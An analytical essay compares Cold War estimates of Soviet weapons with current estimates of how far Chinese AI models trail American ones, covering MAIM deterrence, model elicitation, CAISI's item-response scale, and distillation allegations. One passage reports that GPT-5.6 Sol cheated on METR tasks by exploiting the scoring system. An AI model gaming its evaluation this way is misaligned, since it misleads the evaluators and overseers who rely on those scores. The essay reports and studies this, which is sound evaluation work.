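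AI companies have an innocent reason to stop publishing, since competitors read their papers. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and computing power, citing both competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules for publishing research, including a six-month embargo on papers it considered strategically important. The average score on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates companies on what they disclose about their models, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although the researchers had also changed many of their questions. This documented decline in openness is probably not a sign of a secret project like the Manhattan Project.

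The difference can be put in numbers. Suppose an analyst starts with a 10 percent belief that a rival has a secret state project, and thinks that such a project would produce silence 90 percent of the time. The analyst then has to ask how often there would be silence without a project:

odds after silence = odds before × (chance of silence with a project ÷ chance of silence without one)

In Flerov's case, the chance of silence without a project might be 1 percent. Silence then raises the odds of a project from 1:9 to 10:1, so the analyst should be 91 percent sure there is one. For a private AI company, the chance of silence for ordinary commercial reasons might be 60 percent. Silence then raises the odds only to 1.5:9, and the analyst's confidence from 10 to 14 percent. These inputs are invented, but with almost any realistic ones, silence from an AI company would be much weaker evidence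 than silence from the physicists of 1940.

So silence from a company that usually publishes means more than silence from one that doesn't. If Moonshot or DeepSeek stopped releasing weights and papers, an analyst should take more notice than if OpenAI withheld another model's size. The subject matters too. Flerov noticed that particular people had stopped writing about a particular problem, and he would probably have learned nothing from a count of all physics papers. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would greatly increase its publication count, even though it was withholding the model that wrote them.

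### Whether states can see enough to deter each other

Some strategists want governments to act on estimates of a rival's most advanced project. Hendrycks and colleagues propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten sabotage to deter each other from seeking dominance through superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain. The scheme depends on each state noticing the other's bid in time. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that states can't rely on doing so.

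The commentary gives four reasons. Chips, computing power and data centres are visible but don't reveal better algorithms or more efficient uses of data, which may matter just as much. Progress may come in bursts that are over before a spy's report arrives. Frontier AI work is spread across many laboratories and sites, which makes it harder to watch. The spying needed to watch a rival closely could also be used to steal its methods, and the rival might treat the spying itself as an attack.

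Mistakes in either direction could be disastrous. A state that misses a real project could find itself facing a superintelligent rival, while one that mistakes a national cloud-computing scheme for a bid for dominance could sabotage harmless data centres and start a conflict. Fear of being sabotaged by mistake also gives a state a reason to strike first.

The commentary uses DeepSeek R1 as its example of a breakthrough that outsiders missed, and quotes The Cipher Brief on how surprised officials were. R1 is a poor example of something that couldn't be observed, because DeepSeek had published so much. The commentary's argument is stronger than this example suggests, because a project that a government wanted to hide would be harder to detect than R1.

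Hendrycks and colleagues have partly anticipated the objection. They want states to develop ways to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary consumer services, and to monitor a developer's scientists as well as its buildings. They think that hacking a rival's laboratories is relatively easy, and that AI may eventually help with verification. The commentary's author replies that those AI tools don't exist yet and might arrive too late. He also expects China to learn more than the United States, because American laboratories have weak security and are easier to infiltrate than Chinese ones. Good information might reassure the Chinese government about a lot without deterring it from anything, while Washington would have to guess what Chinese laboratories were doing.

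Another reply is that a state doesn't need to see a whole project, because a single good leak is enough. If 1,000 people know about a project and each has a 0.3 percent chance of exposing it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 95 percent. With 50 people it is 14 percent. Today's frontier models take large teams and many chips, which helps states trying to monitor them. But Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people and no senior insider defected for sixteen years, so the chance per person was clearly far lower in a closed state. It is probably higher among AI researchers, who move between companies. If AI systems take over more of the research, fewer people will need to know about a project, and a leak will be less likely.

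How much a state needs to see also depends on what it is trying to deter. Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatened to retaliate after a nuclear attack, which nobody could fail to notice. Neither side had to know exactly how many missiles the other had, as long as enough of its own would survive. Under MAIM, a state has to act before the dangerous event, based on an estimate. The American agencies' February 1960 projection of Soviet launchers was at least 35 times too high, and the main cost was money spent on missiles. If American policy had been to bomb Soviet missile plants whenever an estimate passed a certain number, the same mistake could have started a war.

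## Testing a model whose abilities show only under the right conditions

Intelligence services may be unable to watch a rival's whole programme, but they can at least test the models it has released. American analysts in the Cold War also relied on tests, but the Soviets ran them, and the analysts could only watch from outside.

### What the SS-9 tests could not settle

The telemetry that American stations intercepted from Soviet missile tests included readings of acceleration, fuel flow and tank pressure. Once analysts had worked out which channel carried which measurement, they could use physics to interpret the readings. A rocket gets lighter as it burns fuel, so the same thrust accelerates it more. If the acceleration reading triples while a stage burns at constant thrust, two-thirds of the rocket's weight at the start of the burn was fuel.

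The National Security Agency took charge of telemetry intelligence (TELINT) in 1959, according to *Cold War TELINT Background*. Until then, each of the armed services had done its own. An NSA history in The Black Vault, an online archive of declassified documents, attributes most of what the agencies learned about Soviet missile development over about a decade to intercepted signals of all kinds.

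In mid-1968 the Soviets began flying their largest ICBM, the SS-9, with three warheads instead of one. Washington argued over whether the Soviets could aim the three separately, though nobody there doubted the number. Time's *Busload of Megatons* explains that a multiple re-entry vehicle (MRV) system drops its warheads unguided in a cluster, so they land around one target. A MIRV system, where the I stands for "independently", has its own propulsion and guidance and releases each warhead over a different target.

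The United States kept about 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs in separate underground silos. If the Soviets had built 300 SS-9s, they could have attacked 300 silos at once with MRVs and 900 with MIRVs. President Nixon wanted Congress to pay for Safeguard, a system for shooting down incoming missiles. His Secretary of Defense, Melvin Laird, argued that the SS-9 had MIRVs and could destroy most of the Minuteman force in a single strike.

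American observers could get close to Soviet missile tests. In April 1969, a Soviet SS-9 missile flew from Tyuratam into the Pacific, where four Soviet ships had formed a large rectangle to record the landing and an American destroyer was inside it. In *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Laird to President Nixon* (1969), Laird wrote that the missile could carry three warheads at least 4,700 nautical miles, far enough to reach five or six Minuteman wings but not the big cities on the American coasts. He also wrote that the Soviets were entering an advanced phase of multiple-warhead testing, but he did not claim in the memo that they could aim each warhead.

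CIA analysts concluded from the test data that the warheads were unguided. *Intelligence Production During The Helms Regime* (Smith, 1995) is an insider's account of the quarrel by the CIA's deputy director for intelligence at the time. When the CIA wouldn't accept the MIRV claim, Laird argued that even unguided warheads would land in a predictable pattern, or "footprint", which the Soviets could fit to a Minuteman field. The Pentagon later suggested that the Soviets might retarget the warheads after launch. CIA analysts thought this was beyond even American engineers, and the agency's head of science and technology began calling the Pentagon's analysts "the inventors".

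The footprint argument wasn't absurd. If three warheads always landed in a triangle of a certain size, the Soviets could hit three silos standing in such a triangle without guiding each warhead. But they would have had to change the triangle's size and direction for each group of silos, which would have required much of the control that a MIRV system provides.

The two sides also disagreed about Soviet intentions. The Board of National Estimates had held for years that the Soviets were not seeking the ability to destroy the American force in a first strike, because it would cost too much, was almost impossible to achieve, and would only provoke the United States to match it. According to CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72*, analysts generally leaned towards the view that Moscow wanted supremacy, but the Board thought Moscow could not realistically expect to achieve it.

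Helms, the Director of Central Intelligence, backed his analysts on the warheads all summer but gave way on Soviet intentions. After Laird objected to a paragraph rejecting the first-strike claim, Helms withdrew the paragraph at a meeting on 4 September 1969. The State Department's intelligence chief restored it as a dissenting footnote. Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, later asked that estimates of advanced Soviet weapons set out the underlying evidence in full.

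In November 1970 Helms reminded Kissinger that the Soviets had tested the three-warhead SS-9 seventeen times by that April, about as many flights as a complete Soviet development programme usually took. Ray Locker, writing for Time, reads the memo as Helms insisting that his agency had been right about the warheads. Later events support Helms. Smith dates the first Soviet MIRV test to 1974. The Pentagon announced such tests earlier, in August 1973, but that was four years after the quarrel.

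The CIA read the SS-9 tests correctly, but its conclusion applied only to that missile at that date, and the reassurance didn't last. *Diverting the Arms Race* argues that Nixon and Kissinger misjudged how fast the Soviets would develop MIRVs of their own. In 1976 a panel of outside experts known as Team B reviewed the same intelligence data as the agencies and concluded that the Soviets were seeking a first-strike capability. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) regards this episode as a false alarm.

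The analysts of 1969 could assume that a Soviet test flight showed roughly the best the engineers could do at the time, because the engineers wanted the missile to work and knew it better than anyone. When CAISI tests a Chinese model, CAISI's own staff write the instructions, choose the software and set the limits, so the model may fail because of their choices.

### What changes a score

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, by choosing its prompts, tools and time limit and by training it further. A model's score depends partly on how well the tester does this.

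Even the answer format a prompt asks for can affect a model's score. When CAISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on three sets of school-competition mathematics problems, it used a prompt from Z.ai that asked for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. The prompt contains no mathematics, but scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. With it, GLM-5.2 scored between 95.5 and 98.6 percent, about level with the best American models. A tester who left out the prompt might have wrongly reported that the Chinese model was weaker at mathematics.

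The scaffold can matter far more. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs reasoning tests, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard scaffold and, on the same day, 99.9 percent with one that used OpenAI's own methods for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair one for comparing models, but an analyst in Beijing who wanted to know what OpenAI could do with Astra would need the higher one. If OpenAI had kept its methods secret, that analyst could have measured only the lower score.

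Testers also have to decide how much a model may read and write before they stop it. CAISI does not simply count tokens, because an agent rereads its earlier work at every step and rereading is cheap. It uses a weighted sum:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × different input tokens + 0.02 × all input tokens, counting repeats

Suppose an agent writes 50,000 tokens and is given 60,000 different tokens to read, which it rereads until its total input reaches 2 million. Its weighted total is 50,000 for the output, 13,800 for the different input tokens and 40,000 for the total input, or about 104,000. CAISI allows 1 million weighted tokens for its hardest software and hacking tasks. The weights are close to the price ratios for GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, for which fresh input costs 17 percent as much as output and repeated input costs 2 percent as much.

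Testing two models with the same token limit can mean spending very different amounts of money on them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports the cost of a simulated attack on a company network with a limit of 100 million tokens. A full run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one Opus run, someone could make about 71 attempts with V4 Pro.

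The number of attempts matters because a model that usually fails may sometimes succeed. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on the same simulated network, it completed the entire attack in one attempt out of ten. Two American models had managed six and seven. If each attempt has the same chance of success p, and the attempts don't affect one another, then

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

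If a model succeeds in 10 percent of attempts, ten attempts give a 65 percent chance of at least one success, and 22 give 90 percent. A model that succeeds 70 percent of the time reaches about 90 percent in two attempts. So a rival with a weaker model and cheap computing power can sometimes make up the difference by trying more often. This works best where failure has no consequences. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, but on a real network the first clumsy attempt might warn the target. The 10 percent figure is also very uncertain, because one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent.

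A model that refuses a task fails it, whatever its ability. Some refusals come from the model's training and others from separate filters that the developer adds. CAISI ran its capability tests on versions of the American models with the filters switched off, so the scores are closer to what Anthropic or OpenAI could do with the models than to what the public can. All the models kept the refusals they had learned in training. That probably made little difference to the Chinese scores, since GLM-5.2 never refused in ten of CAISI's agent tasks that involved attacking software, and AISI reports that safeguards largely did not interfere with its tests of open models.

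Open weights allow further training, which can also raise a score. The software company Cursor built its own coding model by further training a Chinese open-weight one (The Decoder, *China is falling behind in the AI race*). CAISI and AISI tested the Chinese models more or less as released, so their results describe the starting point for a military institute with its own data and engineers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also warns that the behaviour and security of Chinese models may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect.

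The tester also has to decide what counts as a success. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes in half its attempts, based on how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model had cheated, for instance by exploiting the scoring system.

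In an invented example, a model makes ten attempts at long tasks. It solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40 percent if cheating counts as failure, 57 percent if the tester drops the cheating attempts, and 70 percent if cheating counts as success. Only the first rate is below half, so the tester's rule for counting cheating decides whether tasks this long are within the model's time horizon.

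For GPT-5.6 Sol, the highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model behaved the same way in each case. METR had also cautioned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so only the lowest figure is within the reliable range. CAISI has published its own account of how models cheat in agent tests. Counting cheating as failure is sensible if the analyst wants to know which work the model can do properly. But an analyst of cyber threats would want a record of any model that broke into the scoring system, because doing so shows some skill at breaking into systems.

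### How CAISI puts every model on one scale

Benchmarks, standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule, go out of date quickly. Once the best models get nearly everything right, testers replace them, so a model from 2024 and one from 2026 may have few tests in common. CAISI deals with this by using item response theory (IRT), a method that examiners developed for human tests. It estimates the students' abilities and the questions' difficulty together. CAISI treats each model as a student and each benchmark task as a question:

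chance of success = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. The chance of success is 50 percent when the two are equal, 88 percent when ability is two units higher, and 12 percent when ability is two units lower.

A computer estimates θ and δ by finding the values that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. For its May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI used the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks and gave equal weight to each of five subjects: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. In this simplest version of IRT, two models that solve the same number of tasks on the same benchmark get equal credit, even if one solved harder tasks. The difficulty estimates matter when models have taken different tests. They also let CAISI estimate a score from a sample of the tasks,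 as it did for V4 Pro's hacking score.

CAISI then converts θ into points. A lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out at 1260, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at 999, V4 Pro at 800 and GPT-5.4 mini at 749. The gap between GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro is 460 points:

10^(460 ÷ 400) ≈ 14

GPT-5.5 therefore has about 14 times V4 Pro's odds of solving any given task. If GPT-5.5 solves a task 90 percent of the time, its odds are 9 to 1. V4 Pro's odds are then 9 divided by 14, or about 0.64, which is a success rate of 39 percent. The same calculation for other tasks gives the following:

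| Chance that GPT-5.5 solves the task | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 96% | 88% |
| 90% | 67% | 39% |
| 50% | 18% | 7% |
| 10% | 2% | under 1% |

The difference is small on easy tasks and very large on hard ones. CAISI gives each score a margin of error of 28 points. If the errors are independent, the gap is probably between 420 and 500 points, which means V4 Pro would solve the task 34 to 45 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for GPT-5.5.

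A reader who compares this with the published results will notice that they look much closer.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | repairing real software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (not public) | rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
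| FrontierScience | olympiad-style science | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | graduate-level science | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private set) | abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | school-competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | school-competition mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | school-competition mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |

On the hacking benchmark, the average scores give GPT-5.5 only about five times V4 Pro's odds, and no other row where both models missed something shows a larger ratio. Much of the discrepancy comes from averaging easy and hard tasks together. If GPT-5.5 solved half the tasks in a benchmark 99 percent of the time and the other half 50 percent of the time, then by the first table V4 Pro would solve them 88 and 7 percent of the time. The averages would be about 75 and 47 percent, a ratio of roughly three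 in the odds, even though the odds differ fourteenfold on every task. But the formula can also exaggerate a gap if it doesn't fit the models well.

On DeepSeek's own benchmarks, V4 Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 and appeared only two months behind. On CAISI's benchmarks, its performance was close to GPT-5's, eight months behind. CAISI chose all its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not have picked those on which DeepSeek did badly. This makes its estimate more trustworthy as far as the choice of benchmarks goes, but its test setup may still have suited some models better than others.

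### Objections to the CAISI figures

V4 Pro scored above Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience, though its overall score is 199 points lower. Under a single ability score, the higher-rated model should do better on every test. Some of V4 Pro's leads are too small to rely on, but the formula predicts clear leads for Opus 4.6. On a task that V4 Pro solves 96 percent of the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 99 percent of the time.

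The overall figure therefore depends on which subjects CAISI includes. In May, abstract reasoning had the same weight as all of mathematics, although it consisted of a single benchmark, on which V4 Pro did badly. CAISI left abstract reasoning out of its July assessment of GLM-5.2. If it had done the same in May, the gap would probably have been smaller.

*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) raises a more technical problem. Examiners developed item response theory for tests that thousands of people take, but AI benchmarks have few models and very many tasks, and the models' abilities tend to be skewed or clustered. With 35 models, CAISI has at most 35 results for judging how hard each task is, and models from the same company may fail the same tasks for the same reason.

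CAISI says it chose the simplest version because it is easy to understand and predicts results well. It also fits a separate scale for hacking, which partly answers the complaint about uneven abilities. GLM-5.2 scored level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 overall but level with the newer Opus 4.6 on hacking. Epoch AI similarly combines about 40 benchmarks on one scale, according to *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in a publication of CAISI's parent institute, recommend explicit statistical models for benchmark results because they show how uncertain the results are and how difficult each task is. For an intelligence estimate, the separate scores are more useful than the overall score, because a rival that is strong in mathematics and weak at hacking poses a different problem from one that is average at both.

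Critics also distrust the tests that outsiders can't repeat. The Decoder says CAISI "likely has its own political agenda" and notes that an index by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, shows a steadier gap than CAISI does. V4 Pro did much worse on PortBench, which only CAISI can run, than on GPQA-Diamond, where anyone can check a score.

CAISI has a good reason to keep some tests private. Published tasks and answers can end up in a model's training data, so a high score may reflect memory. GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent on the public SWE-Bench Verified, compared with Opus 4.6's 79 percent in May. On PortBench it scored 42 percent against Opus 4.6's 60. If PortBench is a fair test of programming, Z.ai was too generous in claiming that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of the newer Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

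Private tests are not equally private for every model, however. When CAISI runs Chinese weights, the tasks stay on its own servers, but it can reach OpenAI's and Anthropic's models only through cloud services, so it must send the tasks out. ARC Prize calls its ARC-AGI-2 set "semi-private" because a limited number of outsiders may have seen the tasks. There is no evidence that any company trained on them, but the risk of contamination is greater for the American models. CAISI could partly answer the objection by letting a trusted outside body, perhaps from a third country, repeat its tests.

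The choice of tests matters even when nobody hides anything. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported later in 2026 that Artificial Analysis had changed the method behind its index, and that Chinese models had fallen slightly further behind on the benchmarks it added, including one for how often a model makes things up. Part of a change in the index between two dates may therefore come from the method rather than the models.

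The most serious objection is that testers may get more out of some models than others. CAISI gave every model the same simple scaffold and token budgets, followed the developers' recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond. But GPQA-Diamond consists of multiple-choice questions that a model answers without a scaffold. Reproducing the score confirms that CAISI had installed V4 Pro correctly, but it is little evidence about agent tasks, where V4 Pro fell furthest behind. CAISI notes that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in prompts, scaffolds and budgets.

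Testing models under identical conditions is fair only in the sense that every model takes the same test. A scaffold that suits Opus 4.6 may not suit V4 Pro, and the ARC-AGI-3 results show how much the fit can matter. Evaluators could instead spend equal effort finding the best conditions for each model, which would come closer to a rival's true ability but would be harder to standardise. Analysts need identical conditions to compare models, but they need the best conditions for a rival's model to learn the worst it could do. CAISI's published tests mostly use identical conditions.

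AISI writes that its setup "likely slightly underestimates" the best that open-weight models can do, because its staff did no elicitation work designed for them. There is some evidence that the underestimate is slight. AISI first gave each model five attempts at 70 short hacking tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. When it repeated the comparison on its full set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens for each, every open-weight model still matched the same closed models as before. A better scaffold might change that result, since AISI did not report trying a different one.

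On the longer simulated attack, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32 and then stalled. AISI can't tell from the record whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. The difference matters to an estimator because a rival could fix poor planning with better software around the model, possibly within days, while adding the missing skill might require the next model.

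### Testing Kimi K3 on the developer's terms

CAISI and UK AISI ran their limited tests of Kimi K3 through Moonshot's own service, before the weights were released. On the simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the tasks, so refusals don't explain the gap between K3 and the American models.

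The joint test also included ExploitBench, the browser-attack benchmark on which Mythos Preview had scored 57 percent. Each task starts from a known flaw, and the score counts partial progress. K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. The most serious outcome is full control over what the targeted program does. K3 achieved this in none of the 41 tasks, whereas the best American models averaged 20. A reader who saw only the 32 percent would think K3 was about a third of the way to a dangerous ability, but it never completed the last step. The SS-9 dispute was also about the last step, because the missile had the range and the three warheads but analysts disagreed about whether it could aim them.

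GLM-5.2's 24 percent is odd, because CAISI itself had scored the same model at 21.4 percent on the same benchmark two weeks earlier, with a standard error of 0.9. Neither publication explains the difference, which is almost three times the standard error and so unlikely to be due to chance. A standard error describes how much a score would vary if the testers repeated the test in the same way, and does not cover changes to the prompt, scaffold or scoring. The 2.6-point gap would not change any conclusion about GLM-5.2, but it shows how far results can drift when one institute tests the same model twice, and K3 led GLM-5.2 on that benchmark by only 8 points.

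## Measuring a lead that can close within months

The comparison based on Kimi K3's test results was about to change, because both Moonshot and its American rivals were preparing new models. Analysts describe the gap between rivals as a lag, the time between a leading model reaching a level of ability and a rival matching it. For nuclear weapons the lag was years, so an estimate that took months to write could still be useful.

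### Four years between the first two atomic bombs

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. The American monopoly lasted four years and six weeks. American analysts had expected it to last about eight years.

*How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces how analysts arrived at that figure. In October 1946 they expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they thought mid-1953 the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest, though only "remotely possible" (CIA memorandum, reproduced by Atomic Archive). Steury observes that the estimates became more precise but less accurate.

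A committee from the State Department, the armed services, the Atomic Energy Commission and the CIA reviewed the question in a memorandum dated 1 July 1949 and kept both dates. In a covering note, Gordon Arneson of the State Department explained that the agencies now had reliable evidence of a large Soviet programme to make heavy water, which one type of plutonium-producing reactor needs. If the Soviets relied on that type alone, they couldn't have a bomb before mid-1951. Arneson added that military planners used these estimates and wanted to be safe, so the committee assumed that the Soviets would solve their problems fairly quickly. The Soviets tested a bomb eight weeks later, ten months before the earliest date.

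On 3 September 1949 an American weather aircraft flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive debris from the Soviet test. According to William Burr (2009), CIA analysts had so little contact with scientific intelligence that on 20 September they again gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. President Truman announced the test three days later. The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress that the error was only "a few months", which was true of the CIA's earliest date, but its most probable date was almost four years too late.

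The analysts had based their timetable on the American project. Steury writes that they didn't allow for the information the Americans had published, Soviet espionage, the German scientists in Soviet hands, or the advantage of knowing that a bomb could work. Burr estimates that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two.

Analysts also put too much faith in a shortage of uranium ore. The Soviet Union seemed to have little high-grade ore, and Western governments were restricting its access to ore and equipment. In 1947 a source at a German chemical plant reported that it was sending the Soviets 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. The calcium was suitable for making uranium metal, and there was enough to make up to 60 tons a month. The analysts trusted their estimate of Soviet ore reserves and concluded that the programme must be going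 badly. But the Soviets had been mining usable ore in the Urals since 1946 at the latest.

The hydrogen bomb took less time to spread, either nine months or three years depending on what counts as the same weapon. Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* quotes the CIA's historians, who put the Soviet test of August 1953 nine months after the first American one. But that Soviet device used a more limited design. The Soviets did not test a two-stage bomb, the type the Americans had exploded in 1952, until November 1955.

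These intervals suited estimates that covered several years. NIE 11-8-59 made projections to mid-1964, and the next missile estimate made them to mid-1965. Their launcher figures were badly wrong, but in 1964 the agencies still wanted to know how many ICBM launchers the Soviets had. An AI analyst can't count on even the question staying the same for that long, because testers have to replace their benchmarks so often.

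### How an AI capability spreads

Most of the shortcuts that the analysts of 1949 overlooked have equivalents in AI. Published research is the easiest to document. Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) ranks institutions by the number of papers they had accepted from 2021 to 2024 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Tsinghua University came first with 643 and Peking University second with 458. Chinese researchers help write the literature that American companies read, and each country can learn methods from the other.

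Releasing a model's weights makes the whole model available to others that day. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so these releases now mainly spread capabilities from Chinese developers to everyone else. They may become less important. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) says that Chinese developers seem to be keeping their best models to themselves, and Tom's Hardware reports that Alibaba's Qwen 4 is available only through an online service.

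Researchers who change jobs take knowledge with them, and public records show where they went but rarely what they passed on. Recorded Future notes that Tsinghua staff and graduates founded Moonshot, MiniMax, Baichuan and Z.ai. Ideas probably move quickly among people who trained together, though nobody has measured how much time this saves.

Stealing a model's weights would cut the lag to almost nothing, even if the developer had never released the model. In the best-known leak, a mild case, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in early 2023, and within about a week someone had posted them for anyone to download. There seems to be no well-documented public case of a state stealing a frontier model's weights, but a thief would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

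A rival can also rediscover a method for less than it cost the first developer. OpenAI released the first widely known reasoning model in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained it, and DeepSeek's R1 followed four months later. Knowing that the approach worked was worth something, as it had been for Soviet physicists. Training also gets cheaper, because developers find ways to reach a given level with less computing. If that were a rival's only help, then

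lag = halving time × log₂(leader's computing power ÷ rival's computing power)

where the halving time is how long it takes for the computing needed to fall by half. Suppose that is eight months. A rival with a quarter of the leader's computing power would be 16 months behind, and one with half would be 8 months behind. Anthropic cites an analysis that Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. A country that depended on Huawei's chips alone would, by this formula, be about three years behind.

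The published lags are mostly under a year, so Chinese developers must have more computing power than Huawei supplies or some other advantage. Anthropic, which competes with them, points to smuggled chips, rented data centres in Southeast Asia and distillation. Better engineering would also shorten the lags, and the formula can't distinguish between these explanations. Analysts in 1947 faced a similar mismatch between the calcium evidence and the ore evidence, and dismissed the calcium evidence.

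### Distillation and the statement of September 2026

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. Developers routinely use their own large models to train smaller, cheaper ones this way. The dispute is about companies that distill a competitor's model in violation of its terms of use.

OpenAI and Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of this early in 2026. In April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that such campaigns let foreign firms release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint statement naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax,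 StepFun and Z.ai.

Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports the agencies' allegations that since at least late 2024 the six firms have sent millions of requests to versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok and extracted billions of tokens. DeepSeek allegedly used the answers in training V3 and R1. Moonshot allegedly began by mid-2025 and concentrated on software engineering and mathematics. Z.ai allegedly drew on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to improve its models' reasoning. The agencies say that grey-market resellers, known as "transfer stations", hide where requests come from, and that pools of paid accounts share the load. They think the Chinese government probably knew. CyberScoop quotes their claim that distillation is "the core" of the companies' development strategy.

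*Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026) reports that China's embassy in Washington rejected the accusations as a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry". The six companies didn't immediately reply to Shepard's requests for comment. According to Tom's Hardware, several leading Chinese developers dispute that distillation explains their progress.

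DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so 10 billion distilled tokens would be less than 0.1 percent of its training data. That is too little text to account for most of V3's knowledge, but it could still matter a great deal late in training, when developers use a relatively small number of good worked solutions to train a model to reason.

The agencies also object that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of distilled data. At $15 per million tokens, 10 billion tokens would cost $150,000, or about 3 percent of the published figure. The larger cost was the American developers' research, which DeepSeek would not have paid for by buying tokens at any list price.

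Distillation may copy some abilities better than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this is why K3 did well on general benchmarks but badly on hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a company that distilled Claude would collect few examples of that skill. The results for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 count against this explanation. The agencies accuse Z.ai of distillation too, but CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier on hacking than it was overall.

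A better test would be to see how the lag changes when distillation gets harder. The agencies advised American companies to alter the answers they give suspected distillers or quietly switch those users to weaker models, and Anthropic described stronger defences in October. But the Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese firms at around the same time. If Chinese models now fall further behind, either measure could be the reason.

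### The published lags

Estimates of the lead published in autumn 2026 range from two or three months, in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), to as many as nine, in Tom's Hardware. The table gives these and the earlier figures. CAISI's July report names comparable models but gives no lag, so the table's two July figures for CAISI were calculated from the models' release dates.

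| Date | Publisher | Lag in months | What it compares | Method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2025 | Recorded Future | 3–6 | Chinese and American models | public Elo ratings and expert views |
| 2025, published July 2026 | AISI | 6–10 | open-weight and closed models, hacking only | internal tests |
| May 2026 | CAISI | about 8 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | 16 benchmarks on one ability scale |
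| May 2026 | CAISI, from DeepSeek's results | about 2 | V4 Pro and American models | benchmarks that DeepSeek chose |
| July 2026 | CAISI | about 6 | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2, all subjects | benchmarks on one ability scale |
| July 2026 | CAISI | about 4 | GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6, hacking only | the same, hacking benchmarks only |
| July 2026 | AISI | 4–7 | open-weight and closed models, hacking only | 70 short tasks and simulated attacks |
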